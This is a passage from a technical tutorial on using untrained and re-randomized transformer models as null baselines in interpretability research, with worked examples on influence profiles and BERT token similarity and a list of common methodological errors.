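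Combining nulls can reveal where a change came from. The difference between the step-0 model and the re-randomized model shows the effect of weight size, and the difference between the re-randomized model and the trained one shows the effect of how those weights are arranged.

### Example: an influence profile

Chowdhury's formula for the influence of each input position on the final token is an analytic null, because it needs no trained parameters. A researcher should fit the formula's attention weight α to the untrained model, because fitting it to the trained model's profile would build part of training's effect into the baseline.

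Training also changes the total size of the derivatives, so both profiles need to be on the same scale. In the table, every token would have a value of 1 if influence were spread evenly. The trained values are illustrative. A new document begins at position 1,201.

| Position | Predicted | Trained (illustrative) | Trained / predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 205 | 1.77 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 1,024 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.5 |
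| 1,201 | 0.39 | 3.9 | 10 |
| 1,843 | 0.24 | 0.73 | 3 |
| 2,048 (last) | 164 | 230 | 1.4 |

The untrained model would give position 205 about seven times as much influence as position 1,843. Training has reduced that ratio to less than two by moving influence towards the end. Dividing the trained profile by the prediction reveals this shift. In the raw profile, position 205 still has more influence, which could be mistaken for a learned preference for early text.

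But the factor of 3 at position 1,843 is only as reliable as the formula, which underestimates the profile near its minimum, just before the last token. For 24 layers and 2,048 tokens, the formula's highest value is at least about 600 times its lowest for any α. In Qwen2, which also has 24 layers, Chowdhury measured a ratio of only about 100 before training and about 1,000 after it (both rounded to powers of ten).

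Training seems to have deepened the dip by less than a factor of two when we compare the pretrained model with the formula, but by about a factor of ten when we compare it with the measured untrained model. The rank correlation couldn't reveal this problem because it ignores the size of differences. Dividing by a profile measured at step 0 is therefore safer near the end of the sequence.

The peak at position 1,201 doesn't depend on this correction. It is ten times its predicted value, while the value at position 1,024 is half its prediction. An error in the depth of a smooth curve can't produce a peak at one token, so this peak is good evidence of learning, as are the peaks at document boundaries in the pretrained Qwen2.

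### Example: token similarity in BERT

Suppose a researcher finds that tokens in the last layer of a trained BERT-style model have an average cosine similarity of 0.5. The model has 12 post-norm blocks, a width of 768, GELU activations and weights initialized with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the researcher has turned dropout off.

The post-norm algorithm of Giorlandino and Goldt needs two changes to fit this model. It has to include the attention layer's output matrix, which lowers the squared length of the attention output to 0.094 of the shared component, and it has to use the similarity map for GELU instead of ReLU. The MLP adds 3,072 × 0.0004 × 0.1065 = 0.131 to the squared length. With nearly uniform attention over a long context, one block is

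```
attention:  ρ/(1 − ρ)  ←  1.094 · ρ/(1 − ρ)
MLP:        ρ  ←  (ρ + 0.131 · f(ρ)) / 1.131
            f(ρ) ≈ 0.108 + 0.721·ρ + 0.171·ρ²
```

The starting similarity is 0.23, which Kedia and colleagues estimated for BERT's input. The table also has a column for orthogonal tokens, which shows the result of treating the inputs as unrelated.

| After block | Forecast from 0.23 | Forecast from 0 | Trained (illustrative) |
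|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.65 |
| 12 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The similarity of 0.50 in the last layer is almost exactly what the untrained model should have, so it isn't evidence of learning. The layer may still have learned something, because training could have made related words more similar and unrelated words less similar without changing the average. Detecting this would require a separate measurement, such as the difference in similarity between related and unrelated pairs.

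At block 8, by contrast, the trained model's similarity of 0.65 is more than ten standard deviations above the forecast if the standard deviation across random seeds is about 0.02, as a rough estimate suggested for a GPT-2-style model of the same width. The researcher could next re-randomize the weights while keeping their trained norms. If the re-randomized model had a similarity of 0.60 (again an illustrative value), 0.18 of the increase would come from the larger weights and only 0.05 from how training arranged them.

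### When to calculate and when to simulate

Simulating a random BERT takes a few lines of code and one forward pass. One reason to use the equations anyway is that they show what causes a value. If we leave out the MLPs in the BERT example, the similarity still rises from 0.23 to 0.47 by the end of block 12, so attention accounts for most of the increase in the full model. A simulation could show this too, but only if the researcher thought to remove the MLPs and run it again.

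Equations also show how a baseline changes with the size of the model. With 24 blocks instead of 12, the BERT forecast rises to 0.76, so a similarity of 0.7 would be high for one model and slightly low for the other. In Chowdhury's formula, with T tokens and H layers, the last token's influence exceeds its neighbour's by a factor of about

```
T · (1 − α) / (H · α)
```

which is 770 in the example above. Doubling the context doubles it, and doubling the number of layers halves it. A researcher who compares two models of different depths needs to know this before attributing a difference to training.

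A calculated average also has no sampling noise. If a measurement has a standard deviation of 0.02 across seeds, estimating its average with a standard error of 0.002 takes about 100 seeds. Avoiding this sampling error helps when effects are small, although errors from the theory's assumptions are usually larger.

Simulation is better when there is no formula for the measurement, as with auto-interpretability scores and SAE reconstruction error. It is also better for short prompts under a causal mask, where two numbers can't describe the tokens, and for models whose attention is close to concentrating on a few tokens. Anything that depends on the particular random draw of initial weights, such as the favoured output token, requires the model's own step-0 checkpoint.

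For most practical questions, it makes sense to run the randomly initialized model first and then use the equations to explain the result. Both approaches depend on the weight scale, so neither gives a trustworthy baseline when the developers haven't published the initialization.

### Common errors and how to recognize them

Using the wrong weight scale is the easiest mistake to make and to catch. Textbook formulas assume a weight variance of one over the number of inputs, whereas BERT uses a fixed standard deviation of 0.02. The textbook variance would put the forecast for the BERT example above 0.99 after block 12, instead of 0.51. Comparing the forecast with a single random model would expose the error after the first block, where the forecast would be 0.39 instead of 0.25.

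If the weight scale is right but the tokens are wrongly assumed to be independent, theory and simulation agree on random tokens and disagree on real text. In the BERT example, the forecast similarity for tokens that start orthogonal was 0.20 after the last block, so the trained value of 0.50 would look like a large learned effect. Measuring the starting similarity on the actual data prevents this error.

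Some null models are so weak that almost anything beats them. A model only needs consistent embeddings to beat Heap and colleagues' control, and their untrained models did so easily. A researcher who compared only the trained model with this control could have concluded that training made the latents interpretable. Researchers can detect a weak null by adding a stronger one that also lacks learning and checking whether it beats the weak null by about as much as the trained model does.

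The opposite error is to use a null that already contains part of what the model learned. A re-randomized model with trained norms would hide most of the learned increase at block 8 of the BERT example, because it keeps the larger weights that training produced. The position-bias theory of Herasimchyk and colleagues has the same limitation as a null, because its mixing weights come from trained models. A large gap between the step-0 model and the null suggests that the null includes learned quantities.

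Structure present before training can be useful to the trained model, and a researcher who does every step correctly may still wrongly conclude that it isn't. Adebayo and colleagues warned against this mistake in their discussion of architecture. Randomly initialized convolutional networks can remove noise from an image or fill in missing parts when fitted to that single image, which shows that their architecture already contains useful assumptions about images. Similarly, transformers without positional embeddings need the positional information from the causal mask to learn word order.

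Comparing a trained model with an untrained one shows where a structure came from. To find out whether the trained model uses the structure, a researcher has to remove it from the model's activations, for example by subtracting the shared direction, and measure how much worse the model's predictions become.
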